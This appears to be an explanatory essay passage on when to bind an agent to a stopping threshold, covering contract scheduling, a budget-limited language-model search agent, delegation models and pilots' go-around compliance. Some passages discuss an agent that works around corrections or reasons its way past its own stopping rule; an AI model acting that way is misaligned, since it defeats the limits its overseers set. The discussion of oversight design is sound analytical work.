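Changing a schedule's growth factor from run to run can't bring the ratio below 4. To keep the ratio at or below some number *R*, the next growth factor can be at most *R*(1 − 1/*c*), where *c* is the current one. If *R* is less than 4, that limit is always smaller than *c*, so the factor has to shrink with every run. It can't level off, so it must eventually fall below 1, which is impossible because the total time spent can't decrease. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve the ratio of 4.

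### The price of not knowing the deadline

In the worst case, an agent that doesn't know when it must stop gets an answer it could have had in a quarter of the time. If most of the improvement comes early, the shorter run may be nearly as good. But if the algorithm needs at least 10 units to find any answer, an agent that knows it has 15 will succeed, while one on the doubling schedule won't have an answer until it has used 31.

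The ratio also applies only when each run starts from scratch. An algorithm that can reuse its earlier work will lose less. Bernstein and colleagues prove that extra processors also help, lowering the best possible ratio to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.9 with four. But extra processors save only time. Two processors do twice as much work per minute, so the total computation is about 5.2 times what the best answer required. Parallel runs are therefore a poor choice when battery charge or tokens are the scarce resource.

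When a stopping threshold fixed in advance is a limit on running time and the agent knows its value, the agent can plan a single run that fits, with no extra computation to prepare for an unknown stopping time. This advantage does not depend on how good the agent's judgement is. A designer loses it by keeping the limit secret or changing it during the run. It is also unavailable when the threshold depends on something unpredictable, such as the weather.

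Often the agent has a forecast of the deadline. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) give the example of a medical diagnosis system that a doctor will probably consult shortly before a scheduled operation. In their schedules, one run ends exactly at the predicted time. The table uses their formulas to compare some of the options.

| Schedule | Ratio if the forecast is exactly right | Worst case if it is wrong |
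|---|---|---|
| One run lasting until the forecast deadline | 1 | no answer |
| Each run three times as long as the last | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Each run twice as long as the last | 2 | 4 |
| The same, finishing 10% before the forecast deadline | 2.2 | 4 |

An agent on the third schedule can lose the whole benefit if the interruption comes a second early, because its longest run is then unfinished. The 10% buffer in the last row protects against this with only a small loss. It allows for an error in the deadline, just as a fuel reserve allows for an error in the wind forecast.

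### When to check progress

So far the agent has considered only time, but it could also check how good its answer is and stop once further improvement isn't worth the wait. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) found that this monitoring can help when the rate of improvement is uncertain. Their technique accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how quickly an answer loses value with time, how well the monitor can judge the answer, and how much time each check takes.

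Suppose an agent is planning a route, a good route is worth £20, and thinking costs £3 a minute. Half of all routes are easy and take one minute to plan. The rest take four minutes, and the agent has nothing useful before then. Always stopping after one minute is worth £7 on average, and always stopping after four is worth £8. If the agent checks after one minute and continues to four only when it doesn't yet have a good route, the average is £12.50 before the cost of the check. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile if a check costs less than £4.50.

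A monitor doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful here. If it misjudges one route in five, the average falls to £10.50, which is still higher than with the best fixed stopping time. At an error rate of 45%, the advantage disappears. It also disappears if every route takes four minutes, because the check then adds no information.

The timing of the check also matters. Checking after two or three minutes would be wasteful because no route becomes ready then. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end like the car seller's calculation, to decide when to check and when to stop. This requires a profile of how the algorithm's answers usually improve, which a planner can measure before the mission. So a monitored stopping time can still be fixed in advance, like Sun and colleagues' abort policy.

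### Forcing an answer from a language model

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, which also need to think longer about some problems than others. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgements of its own progress with a fixed threshold. Its agent answers questions that need several searches, under strict limits on tokens and searches. The agent explores several lines of research as branches of a tree, and after each step the same model estimates how much closer that step brought it to an answer.

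The harness tracks the budget, so the model doesn't have to estimate what is left. The harness chooses the next branch at random, with weights equal to each branch's score raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the remaining share of whichever resource is scarcer. If two branches score 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of being chosen with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 94% with a quarter left. The agent therefore explores widely at first and increasingly favors higher-scoring branches as the budget shrinks.

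If the agent has no answer when its remaining tokens fall to 20% of the budget or its searches run out, the harness stops the exploration. The harness then picks the most promising unfinished branch and instructs the model to answer from the findings there, without further searches. The last 20% of the tokens is reserved for this fallback. If the agent already has an answer, it keeps looking for a better one until the budget is gone, because an interruption would no longer leave it without an answer.

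Li and colleagues compared this method with taking a majority vote over several independent attempts. They used four sets of questions and measured the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. With GPT-OSS-20B and a budget of five searches, their method scored 33.8% and voting scored 19.4%. Voting needed 20 searches, four times as many, to reach about the same accuracy (33.4%).

Tests on a budget of ten searches show where the improvement came from:

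| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree with branches chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with scores for each step | 30.9% |
| Tree with scores and attention to the remaining budget | 38.8% |

Taking account of the remaining budget added almost eight percentage points. Li and colleagues did not test the forced answer separately, so its contribution is unknown. It may explain part of the advantage on the smallest budget, because the vote counts only finished attempts and can't produce an answer if no attempt finishes.

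The paper also proves that, with a large enough budget, the agent will find enough evidence to answer with any probability short of certainty. But the proof requires a far larger budget than the experiments used, so in practice the agent has to rely on the forced answer. With ten branches to choose from, scores between 0.1 and 1, and seven successful steps needed, the formula requires nearly 2,000 steps for a 95% guarantee, even with the most favourable weights.

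Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that scoring every step uses up part of the token budget. They estimate that a search costs half a cent, while all the tokens in GPT-OSS-20B's smallest budget cost less than a tenth of a cent. An owner who wants to save money should therefore let the model deliberate at length before each search, but an owner whose limit is tokens has less reason to.

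The 20% reserve may also be too small. A single call to the model can produce up to 512 tokens, but at each model's smallest budget the reserve is 400 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B and 200 for the other model tested, Qwen3-30B. A call that starts just above the threshold could use the whole reserve before the harness checks again. A safe reserve would have to cover both the longest possible step and the answer, which comes to 1,024 tokens if both run to full length. That exceeds Qwen3-30B's smallest budget of 1,000 tokens, so a planner would have to shorten the calls instead.

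## Why bind an agent that will know more later?

A planner has to guess the wind before take-off, but the agent can measure it in flight, which seems a good reason to let the agent decide. The statistician I. J. Good formalised this idea in a 1967 theorem. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), the theorem shows that an agent with coherent preferences and probabilities always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell also identifies two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

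The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent that chooses before looking has to take one action, whatever it would have seen. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each observation. If *U*(*a*, *e*) is the expected value of action *a* after observation *e*, then

average over *e* of [best *U*(*a*, *e*)] ≥ best over *a* of [average *U*(*a*, *e*)].

The agent that looks first can always ignore what it saw and do what the other agent does, so it can't do worse on average. Leaving aside the time and energy spent hovering, even an unreliable wind simulation never made the decision worse in the previous section's delivery drone example.

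An ideal agent that is free to choose can stop at the planner's threshold whenever that is best, so binding it to the threshold can never help. Binding does harm when the agent observes something the rule leaves out and is forced to stop when it should have continued. A full policy could do as well as the free agent, but only if it covered every observation that might matter.

### Where the theorem stops applying

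Good's proof assumes that the agent always chooses whatever has the highest expected value, by the same values before and after it looks, and that it revises its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It also assumes that looking uses no time or other resources and does not change the facts on which success depends. Success in the theorem means success by the agent's own values, so the result reassures an owner only if the owner shares those values.

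Noisy instruments alone don't break Good's theorem. Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for uncertain evidence. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* nevertheless calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. According to Wheeler, the standard view among Bayesians is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. For stopping thresholds, such a cost is one of four ways the theorem can fail, and each supports a different argument for binding the agent.

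| Condition | How it can fail | What a threshold can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's values stay the same | Near the summit, a climber cares less about the descent than she did at breakfast | Hold her to the values she planned with |
| The agent weighs evidence correctly | A drone puts too much trust in a poor forecast | Replace its estimate with a simple reading |
| Deciding is free | A drone uses up charge while it hovers to think | Supply an answer without more calculation |
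| The agent wants what its owner wants | A courier paid per delivery flies in weather the owner would avoid | Limit how far the courier can go |

The previous section covered the third failure. Work on the first goes back to Robert Strotz. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) credits models in the style of his 1956 paper with first formalising the value of commitment. These models treat a person at different times as separate players with different preferences. Suppose that at breakfast the climber gives the danger of a late descent a weight of 10, so she wants to go on only if the summit is worth more than 10 to her. By the afternoon she gives the same danger a weight of 5, and will go on for anything above that. On a day when the summit is worth 7, she continues against her earlier wishes, although she has learned nothing new.

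Biased judgement can make free information harmful even if the agent's values never change. Suppose the delivery drone earns £40 by flying on in light wind and loses £60 in strong wind. It receives a free forecast that is right 55% of the time but treats it as right 90% of the time. When the forecast is for light wind, the drone expects to earn £30 by flying on, but the true average is a loss of £5. Half of all forecasts are for light wind, so using the forecast loses an average of £2.50 per delivery, while ignoring it and turning back would lose nothing. Researchers have also measured over-optimism in language-model agents.

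Anyone proposing a threshold should be able to name the condition that fails, because another remedy may work better. If the drone's only fault is that it overestimates the forecast's accuracy, correcting that estimate fixes the problem without losing any good missions.

### How much freedom to leave a biased agent

Economists study the fourth failure with models of delegation, in which a *principal* has the authority and an *agent* has the information. Bengt Holmström began this work in the 1970s. Jain and Roy (2026) use the standard version in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. The right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which only the agent can see. The agent prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and *θ*.

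Imagine a survey drone on a 100-kilometre route, where 0 means turning back at the start and 1 means flying to the end. The right turning point depends on conditions that only the drone can see. Its designers rewarded it for ground covered, so with a bias of 0.2 it wants to go 20 kilometres too far. Its owner can choose among three arrangements:

- Under full discretion, the drone always goes too far by *b*, so the loss is *b*².
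- With one fixed turning point, the best choice is halfway. The average of (½ − *θ*)² is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- Under a cap at 1 − *b*, the drone may turn back anywhere up to that point but can't go further.

The cap leaves the drone its preferred turning point whenever *θ* is below 1 − 2*b*, and the loss there is still *b*². For higher values of *θ*, the drone stops at the cap. Its error then ranges evenly from *b* too far to *b* too short, and the average squared error is *b*²/3. The expected loss is therefore

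(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

This holds for *b* up to ½. When *b* is larger, the owner should ignore the drone's information and fix the turning point halfway. Jain and Roy prove that no other rule does better if the owner can't use payments or lotteries.

| Bias *b* | Full discretion | One fixed action | Cap at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
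| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.2, a fixed turning point produces twice the loss of full discretion because it ignores everything the drone can see. The cap still uses most of that information, and its loss is more than a quarter lower than under full discretion. With a bias of 0.4, the fixed turning point is better than full discretion, and the cap is slightly better still.

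The cap is a stopping threshold that the drone can override only to stop sooner. With a bias of 0.2, the drone must turn back by 80 kilometres. On one flight in five, the right turning point lies beyond 80 kilometres, and the drone turns back an average of 10 kilometres too early. The owner accepts these false aborts in return for less overshooting.

The cap doesn't help on the worst days. If the drone should turn back after 10 kilometres, it will fly to 30, which is still far below the cap. The owner in the model can't prevent this, because only the drone can observe the conditions. In practice, an owner can often measure some of them, such as wind. Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could observe and verify the agent's reasons, a contract could depend on them directly and wouldn't have to trade commitment against flexibility. A planner should therefore put the wind reading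 into the threshold's formula and leave to the drone only what the formula can't include.

The owner does better by fixing the cap in advance than by waiting for the drone to report by radio and then deciding how far it should go. A drone that wants to go further has a reason to exaggerate, and an owner who knows this will discount its reports. By Jain and Roy's formulas, a drone with a bias of 0.2 can credibly convey only whether the right turning point is within the first 10 kilometres. The owner then sends it to 5 kilometres or to 55, and the average loss is 0.061, about twice the loss under the cap. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the owner learns nothing from the reports.

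Jain and Roy also consider what to tell the agent. Suppose a bonus that has no bearing on where the drone should turn gives it a bias of either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The average loss is 0.031 if the owner announces the bonus and adjusts the cap to suit, and 0.029 if the drone doesn't know the bonus and so acts on the average bias of 0.2. The difference is small, but the owner has no reason to announce the bonus before the drone has turned back.

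The model assumes an agent that would work around any attempt to correct it, but many machines wouldn't. If a drone always goes exactly 20 kilometres too far, its designer can program it to turn back 20 kilometres sooner, and the loss disappears. A cap is more useful when the designer can't correct the bias, perhaps because the drone has learned to compensate for corrections.

### When a one-sided limit is enough

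Amador and colleagues study a person who must later divide her money between spending and saving. When the time comes, she alone will know how urgent her spending is, but she will give the future only a fraction *β* of the weight she gives it now. She can rule out some of her later options in advance. The same problem arises with fuel if spending stands for continuing and saving stands for keeping a reserve.

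They prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, as long as urgency has an upper limit. A tempted person whose urgency is *θ* chooses like an untempted one whose urgency is *θ*/*β*. Suppose *β* is 0.8 and urgency never exceeds 10. Someone with an urgency of 9 will then spend as if it were 11.25, which is more than any real need could justify. The planner loses nothing by refusing her the extra spending, and the best limit also restricts some less extreme cases.

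The limit should apply to everyone above an urgency *θ*ₚ, chosen so that *θ*ₚ/*β* equals the average urgency of the people it restricts. If urgency is spread evenly from 0 to 10, that average is (*θ*ₚ + 10)/2, so *θ*ₚ = 10*β*/(2 − *β*). When *β* is 0.8, the limit restricts people with an urgency above 6.7, or a third of cases. When temptation is stronger and *β* is 0.5, the minimum reserve has to be larger, and the limit restricts two thirds of cases.

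The survey drone's cap follows the same principle. With a bias of 0.2, the drone turns back at 80 kilometres whenever the right turning point is between 60 and 100, and 80 is the middle of that range. In both models, the limit is the action that would be right on average for the cases it restricts. A planner can therefore check a threshold against experience. If most of the missions that reach it should have gone further, the threshold is too tight.

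A minimum is always part of the best arrangement, but it isn't always the whole of it. It is enough by itself if higher levels of urgency don't become rare too quickly. For *f*(*θ*), the density of urgency at *θ*, the condition for a smooth density is

*θ* × *f*′(*θ*) / *f*(*θ*) ≥ −(2 − *β*)/(1 − *β*)

for every *θ* up to *θ*ₚ. With *β* at 0.8, a 1% rise in urgency may reduce the density by up to about 6%, and with *β* at 0.5, by up to about 3%. An even spread always meets the condition, and nearly every distribution does if temptation is mild enough.

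If the condition fails, the planner can do better by removing options from the middle as well. Suppose a drone may turn back only at 50 kilometres or at 70. Drones that would have turned back at 55 now do so at 50, and those that would have turned back at 65 go on to 70. If the first group is much larger, the planner gains overall. In other cases the best arrangement may involve *money burning*, which attaches a pointless penalty to an option, such as making a crew circle for ten minutes before it may continue.

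The result also depends on the upper limit to urgency. Amador and colleagues use the example of a Pareto distribution, in which extreme urgency is rare but has no limit. Full flexibility is best if extreme cases are common enough relative to the temptation, which with *β* at 0.8 means an exponent below 5. A minimum reserve is therefore easier to justify for parcel deliveries than for rescue flights, where continuing may occasionally be worth almost any risk.

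### When the planner doesn't know the odds

A planner sending a new drone to an unfamiliar region may have no idea how often each condition will occur. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, judge a rule by its expected loss in the worst state instead of its average loss over all states. If the planner has to fix one set of permitted actions, full discretion is optimal for a bias *b* of up to ½, with a worst-case loss of *b*². For a larger bias, the planner should fix the action at ½, which has a worst-case loss of ¼.

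No partial limit improves on this guarantee, because the drone still goes too far by *b* wherever the limit leaves it free to choose. But a cap at 1 − *b* doesn't weaken the guarantee either. With a bias of 0.2, the drone is never more than 20 kilometres from the right turning point, with or without the cap. Adding the cap will also improve the average result if the states turn out to be evenly spread. Any cap below 1 − *b* would weaken the guarantee.

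Choosing between rules by lottery can lower the worst-case expected loss. In an example from He and colleagues, where the bias is ½, the action is fixed at ¼ with probability 1/3, and otherwise the agent may choose anything from ½ to 1. The fixed action does well when the right action is low, and the agent's choice does well when it is high. The lottery reduces the worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

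Their optimal rule reduces it further. The agent may always take a default action, but never an action in a fixed range just above it. Beyond this gap, the planner sometimes allows a further range of actions, with limits drawn at random. The gap stops the agent from going slightly past the default whenever it would like to, so it leaves the default only when it prefers a much higher action. The rule is still optimal if the planner knows only an upper bound on the bias.

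| Bias *b* | Best fixed rule, worst case | Best random rule, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 |

When the bias is small, the lottery is hardly worth the trouble. Its guarantee also applies only to the average over many draws. In the simple example, if the right action is 1 and the draw fixes the agent at ¼, the loss is 0.56, more than twice the largest possible loss under the best fixed rule. An operator flying thousands of deliveries can average out such losses, but a space agency with one lander can't.

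### Should an agent obey a threshold it disagrees with?

In these models the agent can't choose anything beyond the limit. When nothing enforces a binding threshold, it depends on the agent's cooperation. Pilots, for example, often continue unstable approaches that their airlines require them to abandon. A hiker might decide at breakfast to turn back at two o'clock, but at two the summit looks close, the sky is clear, and she judges that she should continue. The threshold has an effect only if she obeys it when she disagrees with it, and then she is acting against her own best judgement.

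Edward McClennen defended obedience to earlier plans in a 1990 book on what he called *resolute choice*. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) describes a resolute chooser as someone who commits to the plan that seems best at the outset and then follows it, whether or not it still seems best. Resolute choosers can benefit from plans that would otherwise fail. For example, two farmers may agree to help with each other's harvest, but the first will help only if she expects the second to keep his word after his own crop is in. The difficulty is explaining why he should keep it once he has nothing left to gain.

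In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton argues that temptation often changes what people think is best, so the hiker's judgement at two o'clock may itself be a product of her wish to reach the summit. He treats a resolution as an intention meant to withstand desires that the person expects to have later, and he distinguishes *reconsidering* a resolution from *revising* it. A resolution gives the hiker a strong reason not to reconsider when the only prompt is the desire she was guarding against. If she does reconsider, her earlier decision is only one factor among many, and she may well be right to revise it and keep climbing.

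This division answers the objection that people can't create a reason to do something just by intending to do it. On Holton's account, the resolution only has to stop the person from reconsidering, not make turning back the better option. This is justified because people who have the habit of not reconsidering their resolutions generally do better. He accepts that there are exceptions. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go without water for two days, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to persist.

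As evidence, Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments with children who could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting, even when they saw the ones they would get for waiting. The successful ones sang, covered their eyes or, in one case, took a nap. Holton interprets this to mean that seeing the reward prompts reconsideration. If the same applies to the hiker, she would do better to decide on her turnaround where she can't see the summit.

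Refusing to reconsider is harder to defend when the agent has learned something new. Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* supports a general habit of not reconsidering without relevant new information, according to a review by the philosopher Carl Ginet. An agent in flight receives new information every second, but the planner expected much of it. The hiker knew at breakfast that the summit might look close at two o'clock, so seeing it gives her no reason to reconsider. She would have a reason if she came across an unexpected mountain hut with beds for the night.

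The agent itself may be unable to tell these cases apart. If the Norfolk Island captain's distrust of the weather station had been justified, he would have had good reason to discount its reports. Holton allows people to abandon a resolution when they become convinced that its premise was false, unless they are rationalising because they want to abandon it. The captain had some evidence for his view, and he also wanted to complete his plan.

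In his review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet adds a test that planners can apply beforehand. He considers Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone wins a fortune on Tuesday if she intends on Monday to drink an unpleasant toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday she has the money whether or not she drinks, so she has no reason to drink. Someone who makes an ordinary resolution expects any later change of mind to be a mistake, but in the toxin case she expects it to be correct, and so has no reason to hope that she will resist it.

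Some thresholds resemble the toxin puzzle. For example, an operator might believe its drones can safely fly until they reach 20% charge, but promise a regulator that they will turn back at 30% in order to get a permit. The operator expects that once it has the permit, flying on at 25% will be the right decision. Its own resolve is therefore a poor safeguard, so the regulator has to check or enforce the promise.

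### Can the agent guard its own decision?

Holton's book describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, the first to do something and the second not to let that intention be deflected. Liberman objects that temptation puts as much pressure on the second as on the first. In the hiker's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. The summit tempts her, so she seems to have a reason to continue.
2. She can continue deliberately only by intending to, so she seems to have a reason to form that intention.
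3. She can't consistently intend both to continue and to turn back, so she seems to have a reason to drop her intention to turn back.
4. Dropping it rationally requires reconsidering it.
5. Reconsidering it while intending not to would be irrational, so she seems to have a reason to drop that second intention too.

The apparent reason does not weaken from one step to the next, because each step is the only rational way to achieve the one before. A third intention to protect the second would fail in the same way. Liberman claims only that the second intention is not a reliable way to resist temptation, not that people never resist it.

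Liberman considers two replies. One is that the hiker might have separate reasons to keep the second intention. Those reasons would have to support it in nearly every case without equally supporting the first, and she finds no good candidate. A general reason to stick to any resolution might also make people ignore information that should change their minds. The other reply appeals to willpower, but she sees no reason people should have more of it for the second intention than for the first.

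Liberman's own solution replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often act against a desire without being irrational, as when they go to work instead of the beach, so the hiker can reconsider without first giving up the desire. Temptation therefore doesn't automatically undermine the desire. But it still has to be strong enough to influence what she does, and a planner can't be sure of that in advance.

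Holton has another reply, because he thinks the refusal to reconsider has to be an unreflective habit, since someone who deliberates about whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. Liberman's argument relies on a series of apparent reasons, and a habit may operate before the person considers any of them. A drone can have such a habit if its software compares the charge with the limit and starts the return before running any planning program. A language-model agent that reads its stopping rule as an instruction is less protected, since it may reason about the rule alongside its reasons to continue.

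Another reply is that the evidence can favor obeying the threshold. Liberman cites Brian Hedden's proposal that if people's plans are usually rational, and their second thoughts often come from temptation, they should not reopen a decision without strong evidence that the case is different. Suppose that, compared with turning back, a completed delivery is worth 1 and a crash costs 10. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 91%. At the threshold, a drone estimates a 97% chance, but when it gave that estimate in the past, only 85% of flights succeeded. Continuing is worth 0.67 by the drone's estimate but −0.65 by its record. A drone that took its record into account would therefore turn back, as the threshold requires.

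This reply is the most useful for designers because they can measure an agent's record, but doing so requires letting the agent continue past the threshold on some test or simulated missions. An agent can also persuade itself that the present case is an exception. The planner can reduce that risk by listing acceptable exceptions beforehand, so the agent checks the list instead of judging what counts as strong evidence.

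### What enforcement leaves open

An enforced threshold does not depend on the agent's resolve. If the harness ends a language model's run when the budget is gone, the run ends even if the model concludes that it should continue. Liberman's objection does not apply here, because the mechanism has no intentions to undermine. The designer also does not need to know whether obedience would have been rational. But the threshold may still have been a bad one to adopt, in which case enforcement guarantees its bad effects.

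In the delegation model, the best cap for a drone with a bias of 0.2 is 80 kilometres. Any cap above 60 kilometres that still restricts the drone does better than no cap. At 60 the loss is 0.040, the same as under full discretion, and below 60 the drone would do better with no limit. For biases up to a third, the break-even point is 1 − 2*b*, so a planner who sets the cap at 1 − *b* can overestimate the bias by a factor of two before the cap does more harm than good. If the drone has no bias, any cap below the full 100 kilometres makes the result worse, as Good's theorem implies.

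An owner who is unsure of the bias therefore has a reason to start with a loose limit. This depends on the model's measure of loss, in which stopping 10 kilometres short is as bad as going 10 kilometres too far. If going too far means losing the drone, the limit should be tighter.

The planner can be biased as well. A manager who gets the blame for every crash but no credit for extra deliveries will tend to set the limit too low. Enforcing that limit prevents the drone from correcting the manager's error.

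## What do pilots do with abort criteria they can override?

Airline crews must abandon a landing if the aircraft fails a set of checks on the way down. The captain may break this rule only in an emergency, but nothing on the aircraft enforces it, and crews nearly always land even when the aircraft has failed the checks.

If a check fails, the crew must perform a *go-around*, in which they add power, climb away, and either try to land again or divert to another airport. They can do this until they deploy the thrust reversers on the runway.

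### What the crew checks

An approach is *stabilised* when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing. Crews check this at a fixed height, called a gate, which is usually 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. Each airline writes its own criteria. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, list typical limits:

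| What the crew checks | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | Within half a dot to one dot of the runway's radio beam |
| Height | Within one dot of the beam marking the descent path |
| Speed | From 5 knots below the reference landing speed to 10–20 knots above it |
| Rate of descent | 1,000 feet per minute |
| Engine power | Above idle and suited to the approach |
| Configuration | Wheels down, flaps set, spoilers armed |
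| Bank | Wings level by 300–500 feet |

A dot is a mark on the cockpit display that shows how far the aircraft is from the beam. Most policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds even one limit, at the gate or afterwards.

### How often crews obey

About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's statement *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would abandon about 12 of them and continue the rest.

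These figures are older than the statement. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report, takes them largely from a 2011 review. Airlines that tracked their own crews reported privately to the project that compliance had long been between 3% and 5%, although a couple claimed nearly 100%. Campbell and colleagues later repeated the 3% figure without measuring it again, so it describes practice around 2010 and can't show whether compliance has improved since.

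The count also depends on what qualifies as unstable. Blajev and Curtis found that many airlines' monitoring programmes flag an approach only when it exceeds more than one limit, although their policies require a go-around when it exceeds just one. The share of approaches that are unstable by the airlines' own rules is therefore probably higher than 4%.

### Why crews continue

To find out why, the foundation commissioned the Presage Group, a consultancy, to survey pilots online in 2012. The 2,340 who completed the survey described their most recent unstable approach, including what they had noticed, felt and discussed before deciding. About half had both continued one unstable approach and gone around from another within five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other, so that the two groups would be similar. The table compares the groups' answers, scored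 from 1 to 6.

| | Went around | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Had a gut feeling of threat | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Was flying in clear conditions | 73% | 85% |
| Could not see enough outside | 19% | 10% |
| Had water, snow or other contamination on the runway | 12% | 6% |
| Later thought the decision was wrong | 1.43 | 4.15 |

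Pilots who went around and those who continued did not differ reliably in flying experience or fatigue, and they were equally confident that they could fly a go-around. But across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued. Fewer than half of the pilots who continued had discussed going around at all.

In *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013) report that pilots who continued the approach said they put most weight on their own experience and on how well the crew worked together. Those who went around gave the aircraft's instability as their main reason. Few pilots in either group blamed company pressure or low fuel, though those who continued admitted to some peer pressure to land.

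Blajev and Curtis conclude that the pilots who continued were less aware of their situation. But the survey randomised which approach each pilot recalled, but not the conditions on that approach. Pilots who went around had faced poor visibility and slippery runways more often, so some of the extra risk they perceived was real. Memory may also explain part of the difference in perceived risk, because an approach may seem less risky after it has ended in a safe landing.

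### What managers tolerate

Pilots had little reason to expect consequences for continuing an unstable approach. Only 43–50% of each group said their company reprimanded pilots for doing so. In a separate survey of 128 airline managers, 37% disagreed that they debriefed every crew that had broken the go-around policy.

Many managers also didn't know how often their crews broke the rule. Only 42% estimated their own company's compliance, and the average estimate was 34%. Managers who gave a figure below 10% from their flight data were more worried than those who gave a higher one, although only 14 managers gave the lower figure. Blajev and Curtis think most of the higher estimates were wrong, but they had no company records to check them against. The response rate was also low, and they suspect that managers who cared about the subject were more likely to answer.

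The Flight Safety Foundation describes the result as *normalisation of deviance*, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When people break a rule repeatedly and nothing happens, breaking it becomes normal practice. A monitoring programme that ignores single exceedances contributes to this, because pilots learn from it which parts of the written rule their managers don't take seriously.

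### Are the pilots wrong to continue?

Most of these approaches end safely. On average, the pilots who continued agreed that their landing had been normal and disagreed that it had been hard or off-centre. Smith and colleagues mention long landings as an exception, but on average the pilots also disagreed that they had landed long. By the pilots' accounts, most of the go-arounds they skipped would have been false aborts.

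The risk is still much higher than after a stable approach. Blajev and Curtis report that 48% of landing excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, followed unstable approaches. If those make up 4% of all approaches, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. Boeing attributes only 32% of overruns from 2003 to 2010 to unstable approaches, which would make the ratio about 11. These are rough estimates that combine different data sets, and bad weather can cause both the unstable approach and the excursion.

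Going around has risks of its own, including loss of control. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. If every crew obeyed the policy, 10,000 approaches would lead to about 400 go-arounds from unstable approaches instead of 12. At the reported rate, about 40 of them would have potentially hazardous outcomes instead of one. More practice might lower that rate, since go-arounds are rare and pilots with little experience of an aircraft type fly them less well. The project also reviewed 64 go-arounds that had led to published accident or incident reports, and rated 18 as high risk and 25 as moderate. These cases are examples of what can go wrong, but they weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

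These numbers don't show which choice is safer on average, because a potentially hazardous go-around is usually much less serious than a runway excursion. They do suggest that making every crew obey the existing criteria would be an inefficient way to prevent accidents. An airline would do better to identify the unstable approaches that are more dangerous than a go-around and require crews to abandon those.

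The project's main estimate of the benefit is also less certain than it appears. The executive summary claims that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. This figure seems to come from multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided. But excursions are only about 33% of accidents, and 83% of those is about 27% of all accidents. As Blajev and Curtis state elsewhere, the 54% estimate requires that going around could prevent a similar percentage of every kind of approach and landing accident.

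### Moving the threshold closer to the danger

Many pilots think the criteria are too strict. Smith and colleagues asked 1,754 pilots when they would personally go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to go around if they were just over 10 knots too fast, and at 500 feet more than half still saw no need. Their views on flight path were closer to official policy, and by 500 feet only 10% would accept being more than one dot off.

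In their 2017 guidelines, Blajev and Curtis propose separating stability checks from the decision to go around. Crews would check at 1,000 and 500 feet and correct any problem, but would have to go around if the aircraft was still outside the limits at 300 feet. The foundation wanted airlines to try this before it formally changed its guidance.

The project also suggests letting crews adjust some limits before they descend. For example, a policy might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. During the briefing, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway but keep to seven on a short, slippery one. The threshold would then reflect the conditions, but the crew would still set it before they were tempted to extend it during the landing.

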